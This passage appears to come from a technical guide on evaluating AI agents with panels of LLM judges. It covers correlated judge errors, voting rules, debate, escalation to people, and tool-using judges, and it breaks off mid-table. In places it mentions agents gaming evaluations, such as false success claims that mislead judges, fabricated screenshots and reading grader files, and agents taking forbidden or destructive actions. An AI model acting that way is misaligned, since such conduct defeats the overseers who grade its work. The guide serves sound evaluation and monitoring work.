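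The panel had a clearer advantage in ranking chatbots. Its ranking correlated more closely with the ranking from human votes (Kendall's tau of 0.778) than did those of its best member (0.730) and GPT-4 (0.667). Pooling may help because judges tend to favour their own answers. On one set of questions, each model that was also a judge got its most inflated score from itself.

### Effective votes

Condorcet's theorem assumes that judges err independently, meaning that one judge being wrong about a case doesn't change the probability that another is wrong too. Judges of agent work can easily violate this assumption. On task 51, three judges that trust the agent's claim that the images are 1080p will all pass R1, and their votes carry no more information than one vote.

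Most panels fall somewhere between full independence and complete duplication. To measure where, let eⱼ be 1 if judge j is wrong about a case and 0 if it is right. Assume that every judge's errors have the same variance σ² and that every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ. The share of the k judges who are wrong then has the variance

(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

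If n judges were independent, this variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of effective votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, k judges count as k votes. With a correlation of 1, they count as one vote. At a correlation of 0.391, the average in the nine-judge study described below, the results are:

| Judges | Calculation | Effective votes |
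|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 / 1.782 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 / 2.564 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 / 4.128 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 1 / 0.391 | 2.6 |

Going from five judges to nine adds only about 0.2 effective votes, and the total would stay below three however many similar judges were added. The formula describes how much the average vote varies, so it does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

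In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one short text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, the judge decides which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. 100 people had labeled each item, and the most common label counted as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses.

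| Dataset | Panel majority | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel beat the best single judge by 0.2 points on MNLI, which is within the noise, and scored below it on the other three datasets. The predictions come from simulations in which each judge keeps its own error rates but votes independently, and some items are harder than others.

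Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. A developer who skips human review whenever the panel agrees would miss these errors.

Some of these shared errors are debatable, because people disagreed about the items too. All nine judges missed the human label on 51 MNLI items, and on 22 of these the most common human label had less than half of the votes. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

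Kohli tried several possible remedies:

- **Different families.** Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes, slightly below the 2.09 that seven of the nine judges had on average.
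- **Cleverer aggregation.** Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Another standard method, which estimates each judge's error rates without gold labels, lowered it to 70.7%. Weights chosen to offset the correlations helped on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.
- **Different prompts.** Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

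Kohli's four tasks all involve short texts and a choice between fixed answers, so the correlations could be quite different on agent trajectories. A developer also needs gold labels to identify the best single judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, but on MNLI it scored 68.3%, below the panel's 72.0%. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random. Kohli's results are then easier to reconcile with the more favourable ones from Verga and colleagues, because a panel can protect a developer from choosing a poor judge without outperforming a good one.

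Adding many more judges doesn't seem to raise the number of effective votes much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three language-inference datasets and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. A different panel of 32 had 1.68 on a set of comments that people had rated for toxicity. The number depends on what the panel is for. When the aim was to reproduce the distribution of human opinions, not just the most common label, the 32 judges' error on the three inference datasets matched that of 2.3 to 3.8 people.

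Models also make similar errors on tasks other than judging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the second (13% expected by chance). More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, lower than the best model's 90.5%.

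### Whether judges of agent work share their errors

Results on RuVerBench, the benchmark of rubric items for agent work, are more hopeful. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories. They conclude that errors depend more on the judge than on the difficulty of the item.

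They don't define "overlap". The usual meaning is the number of items that both judges got wrong, divided by the number that at least one got wrong. If each judge errs on a share e of the items and the overlap is J, both err on a share 2eJ / (1 + J). Call this share b. The correlation is then (b − e²) / (e(1 − e)). Using the three judges' average balanced accuracy to estimate e gives:

| | Research | Coding |
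|---|---|---|
| Reported overlap | 16.1% | 20.6% |
| Estimated error rate of each judge | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| Overlap if errors were independent | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| Estimated correlation | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Effective votes from three judges | 2.1 | 2.0 |

These figures are rough. The ordinary error rate may differ from the one implied by balanced accuracy, although an error rate of 10% or 16% on coding would only change the correlation to 0.27 or 0.22. The definition of overlap matters more. If it means the share of one judge's errors that another also makes, the correlations fall to about 0.09 and the three judges are equivalent to about 2.5 independent votes.

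The two findings don't really conflict. Overlap is low partly because of accuracy, since judges that make fewer errors have fewer chances to make the same ones. Kohli's judges erred on about a third of the MNLI items, and their average correlation implies an overlap of about 42%, compared with the 19% expected by chance. The estimated correlations on agent work are lower than Kohli's average of 0.391 but within the range for individual pairs (0.16 to 0.60). On the usual definition of overlap, three frontier judges of agent work would be worth about two votes instead of 1.7.

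It is also unclear how much a majority vote would gain from this. On coding, the estimates imply that any given pair of judges is wrong together on about 4.5% of items. A majority of three is wrong whenever at least two are, and the probability of that is

3 × P(a given pair is wrong) − 2 × P(all three are wrong)

The majority's error rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to about 13%, depending on how often all three judges err together. At the high end, the vote would be no better than one judge. A beta-binomial model, in which each case has its own probability of being misjudged, gives an estimate of about 9%. This is a guess, because Peng and colleagues tested repeated votes from one model but not a vote across these three.

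### Panels tried on agent trajectories

There is little direct evidence on panels for agent trajectories, and two of the more relevant studies asked their panels something other than whether the run succeeded. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examined cases in which a cue had led a judge of agent runs to change its verdict for the worse. Three models labelled the cause of each change as over-trust, too little investigation or hallucination. Their majority label matched the human label in 74.2% of 97 cases, a lower rate than the strongest member, Claude Opus 4.7, achieved alone. DeepSeek-R1 did no better than chance, but it and Llama 4 Maverick together outvoted Opus in nine cases, which left the panel with three fewer correct labels than Opus.

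*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked judges to find the step at which each of 47 failed runs went wrong. Four judges behaved like two groups. One group tended to pick early steps and flag decoys, while the other picked late steps and more often reported no mistake. A majority vote among such judges depends partly on how many from each group the developer includes, and agreement within a group is weak evidence that the answer is right.

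Part of the disagreement between the groups was noise, because GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3 each gave the same answer in all three passes on only a minority of the runs tested. A developer should therefore measure how often each judge disagrees with itself before treating disagreement between judges as a sign of useful variety.

### Choosing the members

Replacing some of the most accurate judges with weaker ones can make a panel more accurate, because the top judges may duplicate one another's errors. Li and colleagues tested every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 judges. On all four datasets, some other panel was more accurate than the panel of top scorers and more varied in its errors. Replacing one or two of the top scorers raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges removed ranked between first and sixth individually, and their replacements ranked between 15th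 and 32nd.

A weaker judge helps if it is right on cases that the stronger ones miss, but a judge that is guessing adds variety without adding information. This difference may explain why weaker members did harm in *Grounded but Not Immune*. A judge's individual accuracy and model family are not enough to determine which kind it is. Li and colleagues also chose and scored their panels on the same items, so their already small gains could shrink on new ones.

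Judge models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

A developer can test a proposed panel on the labelled runs already collected for measuring a single judge:

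1. Record whether each judge is right or wrong on each case, and calculate the correlation between every pair.
2. Remove one judge at a time and see whether accuracy changes. In Kohli's panel, removing any of six of the nine judges raised the majority's accuracy on MNLI, with Gemini 2.5 Pro giving the largest gain, at 1.3 points.
3. Compare the resulting panel with the best single judge on labelled cases that played no part in choosing either.

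Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 to 300 items, but Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of them. If the judges err on only 10% of items, you would need roughly three times as many labels to observe the same number of errors.

### Majority, unanimity and veto rules

A panel also needs a rule for turning its votes into a verdict. A unanimity rule can require every judge to pass a run, which lets any one judge reject it, or require every judge to fail a run before it is rejected, which lets any one judge accept it.

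To see the effect of each rule, take three judges that each wrongly pass 15% of bad runs and wrongly fail 10% of good ones. The table gives the error rates if their errors are independent, and if they have Kohli's average correlation of 0.391 under the beta-binomial model:

| Rule | False passes, independent | False fails, independent | False passes, correlated | False fails, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
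| One judge | 15% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 6% | 3% | 13% | 8% |
| Any judge can veto | 0.3% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| One pass is enough | 39% | 0.1% | 28% | 3% |

Correlation between the judges' errors removes most of the benefit of a majority vote. Letting judges veto a pass still cuts false passes by about two thirds but nearly doubles false fails.

Whether a veto is better than a majority vote depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common harmful runs are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain a harmful action. With correlated judges, a majority vote would miss about 13 of them and raise 73 false alarms, while a veto would miss about 5 and raise 173. The veto therefore adds about 12 false alarms for each additional harmful run it catches, so it is the better rule if missing a harmful run is more than 12 times as serious as a false alarm. If only 10 runs in 1,000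 were harmful, it would add about 136 false alarms for each additional catch. Accepting a run when any one judge passes it makes sense only if rejecting good work is the more serious mistake.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested the veto rule on 492 database queries written by six open models. The same models served as judges in every possible committee of one to six members, and a committee accepted a query only if every member approved it. The researchers determined which queries were correct by running each one on ten databases and comparing the results with those of a human-written query. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more of the correct ones.

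The results depended on which models were in the committee as well as how many, and the best committee for one model's queries was not always the best for another's. Ullah and Serwadda recommend a small committee of strong models when false passes are worse than false fails. They did not test majority voting, so their results can't show whether a veto is better than a majority vote despite its extra false fails. Their judges also graded short queries, which are much easier to judge than long trajectories.

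A panel that uses a veto rule is very sensitive to its harshest judge. When *iOSWorld* rescored 128 phone-agent runs with five alternative judges, one wrongly failed 27 runs, while the others were mostly too lenient when they erred. A veto panel that included this judge would wrongly fail at least those 27 runs, however good its other judges were, but under a majority rule the others could outvote it.

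A single strict judge may let through as few bad runs as a veto panel for less money. One judge tested for *MM-ToolSandBox* passed only 2 of the 56 runs that people had failed, a false-pass rate of 3.6%, but its strictness makes it understate the agents' success rate. The judge in *ScopeBench* flagged all 57 runs that five annotators unanimously considered violations. Eight of its nine false alarms were on runs that one or two annotators had also flagged, so many were borderline cases that a person might want to see anyway. Before paying for a veto panel, a developer should check how many good runs a single judge rejects when its cut-off is set to match the panel's false-pass rate.

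Different rubric items can also use different voting rules. If a run must pass ten items and each item has a three-judge veto with the correlated error rates above, only about 12% of perfect runs would pass, assuming errors on different items are independent. With a majority vote on each item, about 43% would. On task 51, a majority vote would make more sense for the image size and the hidden text, while keeping the veto for whether the agent deleted the user's other files. A wrong veto does less damage if it only holds the run for a person to check.

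## Handling disagreement between judges

A majority vote settles a two-to-one split without accounting for the reasons behind each verdict. The dissenting judge may have found a decisive line in the log that the others missed, or it may have misread the rubric item. To find out which, a developer can have the judges discuss the case, give them different roles or evidence, or send the case to a stronger judge or a person.

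### Letting the judges discuss a case

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, had several copies of one model discuss which of two chatbot answers was better. By default, a discussion ran like this:

1. Each judge receives the question, both answers and a description of its role.
2. The first judge writes its assessment.
3. The program adds that message to the second judge's prompt, and the second judge replies. Any further judges follow in turn.
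4. The judges go through a second round with the earlier messages in view.
5. The program takes a majority vote, or averages the scores if the judges gave scores. The judges don't have to agree.

On 80 questions, discussion between judges raised agreement with the human verdicts from 53.8% to 60.0% for GPT-3.5, a gain of five questions, and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4, a gain of two. More rounds of discussion did not clearly improve agreement.

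On task 51, discussion would help if one judge quoted the log line that sets the image size to 768 pixels and the others had overlooked it. It would hurt if a judge that relied on the agent's closing message led the others to change a correct verdict. Later experiments found more harm from discussion than Chan and colleagues did.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small open models on judging whether a solution was correct, given the question and a reference answer. In the debates, three judges gave independent verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% after debating, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone. The best debate between different models scored 84.5%, which was 3.3 points below its strongest member. Votes without debate among the top judges stayed within a point of the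 best single judge. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread. An agent's log contains more evidence to discuss, so the losses from debate may be different when judges grade agents.

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate makes biases worse. A judge scored two answers, a critic challenged the scores, and the judge could then revise them. The researchers made changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of the answers, and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same. When GPT-4o-mini debated a copy of itself, its consistency under swapping fell from 79.3% to 66.7% after one round and was 64.8% after three. Consistency also fell in the first round for every other pair of models and every other bias they tested. But the prompt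 encouraged the critic to disagree, which could make verdicts less stable even without a shared bias. The experiment also didn't measure accuracy.

Ma and colleagues had better results with a meta-judge, a model that reads several independent judgments and picks one or writes its own. Its consistency was usually within about two points of a single judge's. In this design the first judges can't influence each other, but the meta-judge can still repeat an error they share.

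### Who persuades whom

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) examines which judges change their minds. The judges read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about a scientific or technical development, then discussed it with each other. The researchers had given about half the judges a true belief about the topic and the other half a false one, so accuracy near 50% is largely a result of the design.

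| Panel | Accuracy before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of one model, free to differ | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges drawn from five models, free to differ | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The first row gives the accuracy of the group's decision, and the other two give the average accuracy of its members. The drop in the second row could be due to chance.

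Judges tended to move towards the majority. In panels of three copies of one model that had to agree, judges in the minority changed their verdict 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. In panels of seven copies, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. Discussion favoured the correct answer in the mixed panels of seven, where minority judges who were right gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and those who were wrong corrected theirs 27.8% of the time.

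The mixed panels are the strongest evidence that discussion helps, but the result is hard to interpret. Their members also had different personas, so the gain may not come from the different models alone. Carro and colleagues also did not test a plain vote with mixed panels, which might have beaten the average member without any discussion. Groups of people did not become more accurate by talking to each other after reading the argument (63.0% before, 62.2% after).

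If a developer does use discussion, the judges should record independent verdicts first and be free to keep disagreeing. The developer should also use those first verdicts to decide which cases are doubtful, since later agreement may only reflect pressure from the majority. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), which concerns models solving problems together, has a useful discussion prompt under which each model should change its answer only for a concrete logical reason. A separate model then checks whether the minority has brought new evidence or found an error in the majority's reasoning. For agent runs, a developer could require a judge that changes its verdict to quote the log line that persuaded it, and use a program to confirm that the line exists.

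### Giving judges different roles or evidence

The easiest way to make judges differ is to give the same model several role prompts. In Chan and colleagues' test, the gain for GPT-3.5 disappeared when both judges had the same role description. Laddha and colleagues found that role prompts affected stronger judges much less. Across six roles, including strict, lenient and safety-focused ones, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points when it gave quick verdicts. The weaker LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 10.2 points when told to be lenient.

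These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether roles make judges' errors less correlated. Kohli found that ordinary rewording left the correlation almost unchanged, but did not test role prompts, so the benefit is unproven. A developer can test it by running one model on labelled cases with and without the roles, asking the same question each time, and comparing the error correlations.

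Judges can also disagree because they check different things. For a customer-service agent, one judge could compare the tool calls with the company's policy while another compares the final database with the customer's request. If the policy judge fails a run and the database judge passes it, both may be right, because the agent may have reached the correct result after skipping a required check. A majority vote makes no sense in this case, so the run should pass only if both judges pass it.

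Using one judge for policy and another for outcome ensures that both are checked, but it doesn't provide a second opinion on either. If the policy judge misses 15% of violations, the outcome judge won't catch them. False fails also add up, because a run has to pass both judges.

A second judge gives a real second opinion only if it answers the same question from different evidence. On task 51, one judge could look for the image size in the log while the other reads it from the files. A false claim in the agent's closing message could mislead the first judge but not the second, so their errors would plausibly overlap less, though a developer would still have to measure this.

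Ma and colleagues provide some indirect support. They used a critic modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. After three rounds of debate with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answers were swapped was 83.1%, compared with 79.3% alone. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were mixed. On one of the two datasets, its consistency was lower after the debate (78.8%) than alone (82.3%), so adding a judge that can't make a particular error does not guarantee that the other judge will stop making it.

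### Escalating doubtful cases

With escalation, a cheap judge decides the clear cases and sends the rest to a stronger judge. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. The first judge returns a verdict and a confidence score. If the score is at or above a set threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the case goes to the stronger judge, which has its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a person can take the case.

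The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The guarantee is that

P(judge agrees with the human label | c ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration cases. For one judge, the procedure for setting λ is:

1. People label a calibration set. Jung and colleagues used 500 cases in most of their tests.
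2. A program starts with a very high threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases that reach it.
3. It calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate from the binomial distribution. The fewer the cases, the further this limit lies above the observed rate.
4. If the limit is no higher than α, the program lowers the threshold and repeats the calculation. It keeps the last threshold that passes.

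With δ set to 10%, certifying 95% agreement takes at least 45 accepted cases, even if the judge makes no mistakes on them.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the new cases. Rubric items from the same run are not independent. Jung and colleagues also assume that disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls.

The guarantee covers only the average over accepted cases. Like raw agreement, it can hide many false passes when most runs are good, so a developer worried about them should calibrate the "pass" verdicts separately.

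Any confidence score can be used, but a poor one leads to more escalation. GPT-4's stated confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55 on one dataset. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge several times, each time with examples labelled by a different human annotator, and averaged the probabilities, which raised the AUROC to 0.72.

Tests of the full method used human preferences between pairs of short texts. With a target of 85% agreement on chatbot answers, the method met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data and decided 63.2% of the cases. With a target of 90% on summaries, it decided 55.7% of the cases. It also worked when the calibration and test answers came from different chatbots. Agent trajectories are longer and can fail in more ways, so a threshold set on chat answers should not be reused for them.

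The cases the judges declined were also harder for people. On chatbot answers, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on declined cases, compared with 90.2% on accepted ones. One reviewer may therefore not be enough for an escalated case.

### An example with 1,000 runs

A simple way to measure confidence is to run three cheap judges and treat a case as clear if all three agree. Suppose the three correlated judges from the previous section grade 1,000 runs, half of them good. Each judge wrongly passes 15% of bad runs and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. Under the same model of correlated errors, they agree on about 801 runs and split on 199, so roughly 20% are escalated.

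Suppose a stronger judge is right on 80% of the split cases and human reviewers are right on 95%. The expected number of errors is then:

| Part | Runs | Majority vote decides splits | Stronger judge decides splits | People decide splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 801 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Judges split | 199 | 67 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 103 | 76 | 46 |

The majority is wrong on a third of the split cases, so these are good cases to escalate to reviewers. But even if the reviewers judged every split case correctly, the 36 errors on which all three judges agree would remain, and about 23 of those are false passes.

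Kohli's nine judges show the same pattern, but people would have to review far more items. The judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 language-inference items, and their majority was right on only 63.1% of these. If people had reviewed all 681 without error, they would have removed 251 of the panel's 280 errors.

### Checking cases on which the judges agree

Agreement is a poor sign of correctness when judges share errors, as the 9.1% error rate on Kohli's unanimous items shows. Jung and colleagues' calibration can account for this because it compares verdicts with human labels rather than with other judges' verdicts. In the example above, about 400 of 500 calibration runs would be unanimous, and about 18 of those would be wrong. The observed error rate would be 4.5%, with an upper limit of about 6.1% when δ is 10%, so the developer could guarantee 93% agreement with human labels on unanimous cases,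 but not 95%.

The guarantee may stop holding when the agents change. If a new agent writes reports that convince all three judges, shared errors will rise while split votes stay the same or fall, so the escalation rate would not reveal the problem. People must therefore review a random sample of unanimous cases for as long as the judges are in use.

If people review 100 of the 801 unanimous runs and find five errors, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 2% to 11%. If they find none, the rate could still be as high as 3%. If false passes matter most, more of the sample should come from unanimous passes. The developer also has to weight the results when estimating the judges' overall error rate, because people would review every split case but only one in eight unanimous ones.

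A sample of this size measures the rate of shared errors but corrects only four or five of the 36. If the rate is too high, the developer has to send more cases to people, or change the judges or the evidence they are given.

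## Building a judge that inspects files and runs tools

If the log of task 51 doesn't include the image size, someone has to open the images to find it. A tool-using judge can do this itself, but it then has to choose what to fetch, decide when it has enough evidence, and avoid concluding more than the evidence supports.

### The evidence-gathering loop

For each rubric item, the judge goes through these steps:

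1. Read the item and work out what would make it true or false.
2. Choose the evidence that would settle it, such as a file, a database record or a line in the log.
3. Fetch that evidence with a tool.
4. Decide whether it is sufficient. If not, return to step 2 with a different source or a narrower question.
5. Return pass, fail or undecided, along with the artefact that supports the verdict, such as a file path and a measured value.

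Suppose a rubric item asks whether all the images in `results/` are 1,080 pixels high. The judge can fail the item after finding one image that is 768 pixels high. To pass it, the judge must check the height of every image, which requires a complete list of the files. Likewise, the judge needs the complete log to confirm that the agent did not do something.

The artefact lets a person check the verdict in a few seconds by opening the named file and comparing its height with the reported one. A program can run the same check on every verdict.

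A developer also has to decide how many of the judge's checks to fix in advance. You et al. distinguish judges that follow a prescribed sequence of checks, those that plan their checks for each case before starting, and those that revise the plan as results come in. A prescribed sequence applies the same checks to every agent, so scores are easier to compare and the cost is easier to predict. But if the checks cover only `results/` and the agent saved its images in `output/`, the judge will report that there are no images. A judge that revises its plan can search for them, though it may then examine one agent's work more thoroughly than another's. A reasonable compromise is to fix the rubric items and the minimum evidence required for each, and let the judge decide how to find that evidence.

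### Choosing the evidence

Each source of evidence has its own blind spot:

| Source | What it can settle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory text | What the agent tried, and in what order | Effects that no tool output mentions |
| Files | The content and format of the finished work | How the agent produced it |
| Live state | What a database or application contains now | Changes that the agent made and later undid |
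| Server logs | The requests that a service received | Anything the agent did outside that service |

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, built a benchmark of 300 tasks that combines several of these sources. The tasks include office work with simulated email and calendar services, work with images and video, and consultations with a simulated user. Each run produces three records that do not depend on the agent's own report:

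- An execution trace, which the system stores outside the agent's sandbox.
- Audit logs from the simulated services, which record every request and its parameters.
- A snapshot of the environment, which the system takes after the agent stops by running verification commands and collecting the output files.

The grading scripts and reference answers enter the sandbox only after the agent has stopped, so it can't read them while it works.

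The tasks have 2,159 rubric items, about seven per task. Ordinary code checks objective conditions, such as whether a file has the required fields, and a language model judges open-ended ones, such as the quality of a text. On 300 of the items judged by the model, it gave exactly the same score as people 95% of the time. Where possible, the model examines the finished product. In one task, the agent has to draw a floor plan from a video, and the judge examines the rendered drawing instead of the code behind it. In the run that Ye and colleagues describe, the drawing had eight of the nine objects but only four of the ten spatial relations between them.

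A program does the safety checks without using a model. In 86 of the tasks, it compares the tool calls and audit logs with a list of forbidden actions, such as emailing an unauthorised recipient, and sets the score to zero if it finds any match.

To find out what a simpler judge would miss, Ye and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript, including every tool call, and the grader's source code, but withheld the audit logs and snapshots. In a second test, they added the complete audit logs. The benchmark's own checks had found problems in five agents' runs, and the table shows how many of those problems each version of the judge missed. A robustness failure means the agent did not recover from a tool error.

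| Judge's evidence | Safety violations missed | Robustness failures missed | False alarms on clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 12 of 27 | 15 of 118 | 0 of 50 |
| Transcript and audit logs | 12 of 27 | 16 of 118 | 2 of 50 |

Across runs from all 14 agents, the judge that read only the transcript missed 37 of 96 safety violations (38.5%) and 18.5% of robustness failures.

The judge missed the same 12 violations when it was given the logs (second row of the table), which suggests that the missing logs were not the cause. Ye and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from running the checks as code, because the judge doesn't reliably apply a rule across a long text even when it has both the rule and the relevant record. They tested only one inexpensive judge model, and it could not run searches. A tool-using judge that filtered the log for forbidden calls might do much better.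 The lesson for developers is to write a check as code wherever the criterion allows it, and to let the judge search long logs instead of pasting them into the prompt.

The comparison can't show what the benchmark's own checks missed, since those checks defined the 27 violations and 118 failures. In a blinded review, human reviewers agreed with the checks on all 12 disputed safety cases and 13 of the 15 disputed robustness cases. But they found a problem in 2 of 50 cases that both the checks and the simpler judge had cleared.

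### Mind2Web 2's script for each task

*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on prescribed checks. In its 130 tasks, search agents must find information on the web and cite their sources. In one task, the agent looks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. Each task has its own judge, a Python script that uses a language model (o4-mini) for two jobs. The Extractor pulls names, prices and links out of the agent's answer. The Verifier then answers one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether the page behind a link supports the stated price.

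The script works through a rubric tree, which has 50 nodes on average and 603 in the largest case. Each leaf scores 0 or 1. Further up, the script calculates scores as follows:

- If any critical child scores below 1, the parent scores 0.
- If all critical children pass, the parent's score is the average of its non-critical children.
- If there are only critical children and they all pass, the parent scores 1.

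In the furniture task, the budget is critical but the five items are not, so an answer with four correct items scores 0.8 within the budget and 0 over it. The script also skips checks that depend on a failed one. For example, if the agent found the wrong paper, the script does not check the email address of the paper's first author.

These judges take a lot of work to build. A language model drafted and debugged each script, and people then refined it in two stages. Writing the tasks and building the judges took at least 1,000 hours. The effort makes sense for a benchmark that many agents will attempt, but not for a request that one user makes once.

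To test the judges, an evaluator who had not helped build them labelled 720 leaf verdicts from 15 tasks, with two answers per task, and disagreed with the judges on 35. An experienced developer of the judges then reviewed those 35 with the evaluator, and they attributed 27 to human error. Of the remaining eight, three occurred because the Verifier was too strict or too lenient, four because the information was in a collapsed section of a web page that the automated retrieval couldn't access, and one because two cited sources gave different years. Gou and colleagues exclude that last case and report 7 errors in 720, or 99.03% correct.

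This figure is probably a little high. Before the review, the evaluator and the judges agreed on 95.1% of the verdicts. The review covered only the disagreements, so cases where both were wrong would have been missed, and someone who had built such judges helped decide which verdict was right. The 720 verdicts also come from only 30 answers. The errors are still informative, because four of the seven arose in fetching the page and three in judging it.

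### WeaveBench's fresh judge for each run

The judge that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveBench*, describe has more freedom. Their 114 tasks require an agent to use both a graphical desktop and the command line. For every run, a program starts a new copy of the judge in a separate process, with its own workspace and no memory of earlier cases. The judge is itself an agent, built on GPT-5.5, and it can open files, view images, run shell commands and read the trajectory. It works over several turns:

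1. It splits the specification of each deliverable into three to eight clauses, and keeps exact conditions such as "at least 100 items".
2. It looks for evidence on each clause, reopening files and returning to suspicious parts of the trajectory as needed. It views images one at a time, because a judge that receives many at once may skip some.
3. It marks each clause as satisfied, partly satisfied or false, and quotes one line of evidence.
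4. It scores each deliverable by adding the satisfied clauses to half of the partly satisfied ones and dividing by the total. If a mandatory clause is unmet, the score can't exceed 0.40.
5. It scores eight aspects of the whole run, including whether the evidence is genuine and whether the agent followed instructions. The final score is the average of these eight or the overall deliverable score, whichever is lower.

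The judge starts by assuming that a clause fails, and it can credit only what it has observed itself. But if a file is missing, the judge searches the trajectory for signs that the agent did the work, and it can mark the clause as partly satisfied if it finds them.

It also looks for nine kinds of shortcut, such as drawing a fake screenshot with a graphics library. A shortcut sets the score to zero only if the judge can quote the evidence word for word and its confidence is at least 0.85.

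Li, Zhou and colleagues rescored the runs with a judge that saw only the final deliverables and did not look for shortcuts. That judge passed 53.5% of GPT-5.5's runs, while the full judge passed 33.3%. Across the four GPT models in the comparison, the gap ranged from 10.3 to 20.2 percentage points. Seeing the trajectory and searching for shortcuts together lowered the pass rates substantially, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from reopening files over several turns. A useful further test would be to give a single-call judge the same files and trajectory. The comparison also doesn't show that the lower figures are correct. A co-author spot-checked the verdicts, which is weaker evidence than independent labels.

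### A judge that creates the situation

Some requirements never come up during a run. If nobody breaks a promise to a character in a simulated family, the recording won't show how that character handles broken promises. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by having the judge play one member of a family of five in a life-simulation game.

For each of 32 criteria, the judge uses read-only tools to look up the characters' relationships and recent events. It then plans a situation, creates it by talking and acting in the game, and watches what the target character does. For example, it asks a character to fetch a coffee, then waits to see whether the character fetches it or only agrees to. If the evidence is not clear enough, the judge tries another approach. Its verdict is pass, fail or insufficient evidence.

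The researchers compared this judge with two others that worked from recorded sessions. All three used GPT-5.4-mini.

| Judge | Criteria decided | Agreement with people | Failures identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a recording once | 56% | 33% | 8% |
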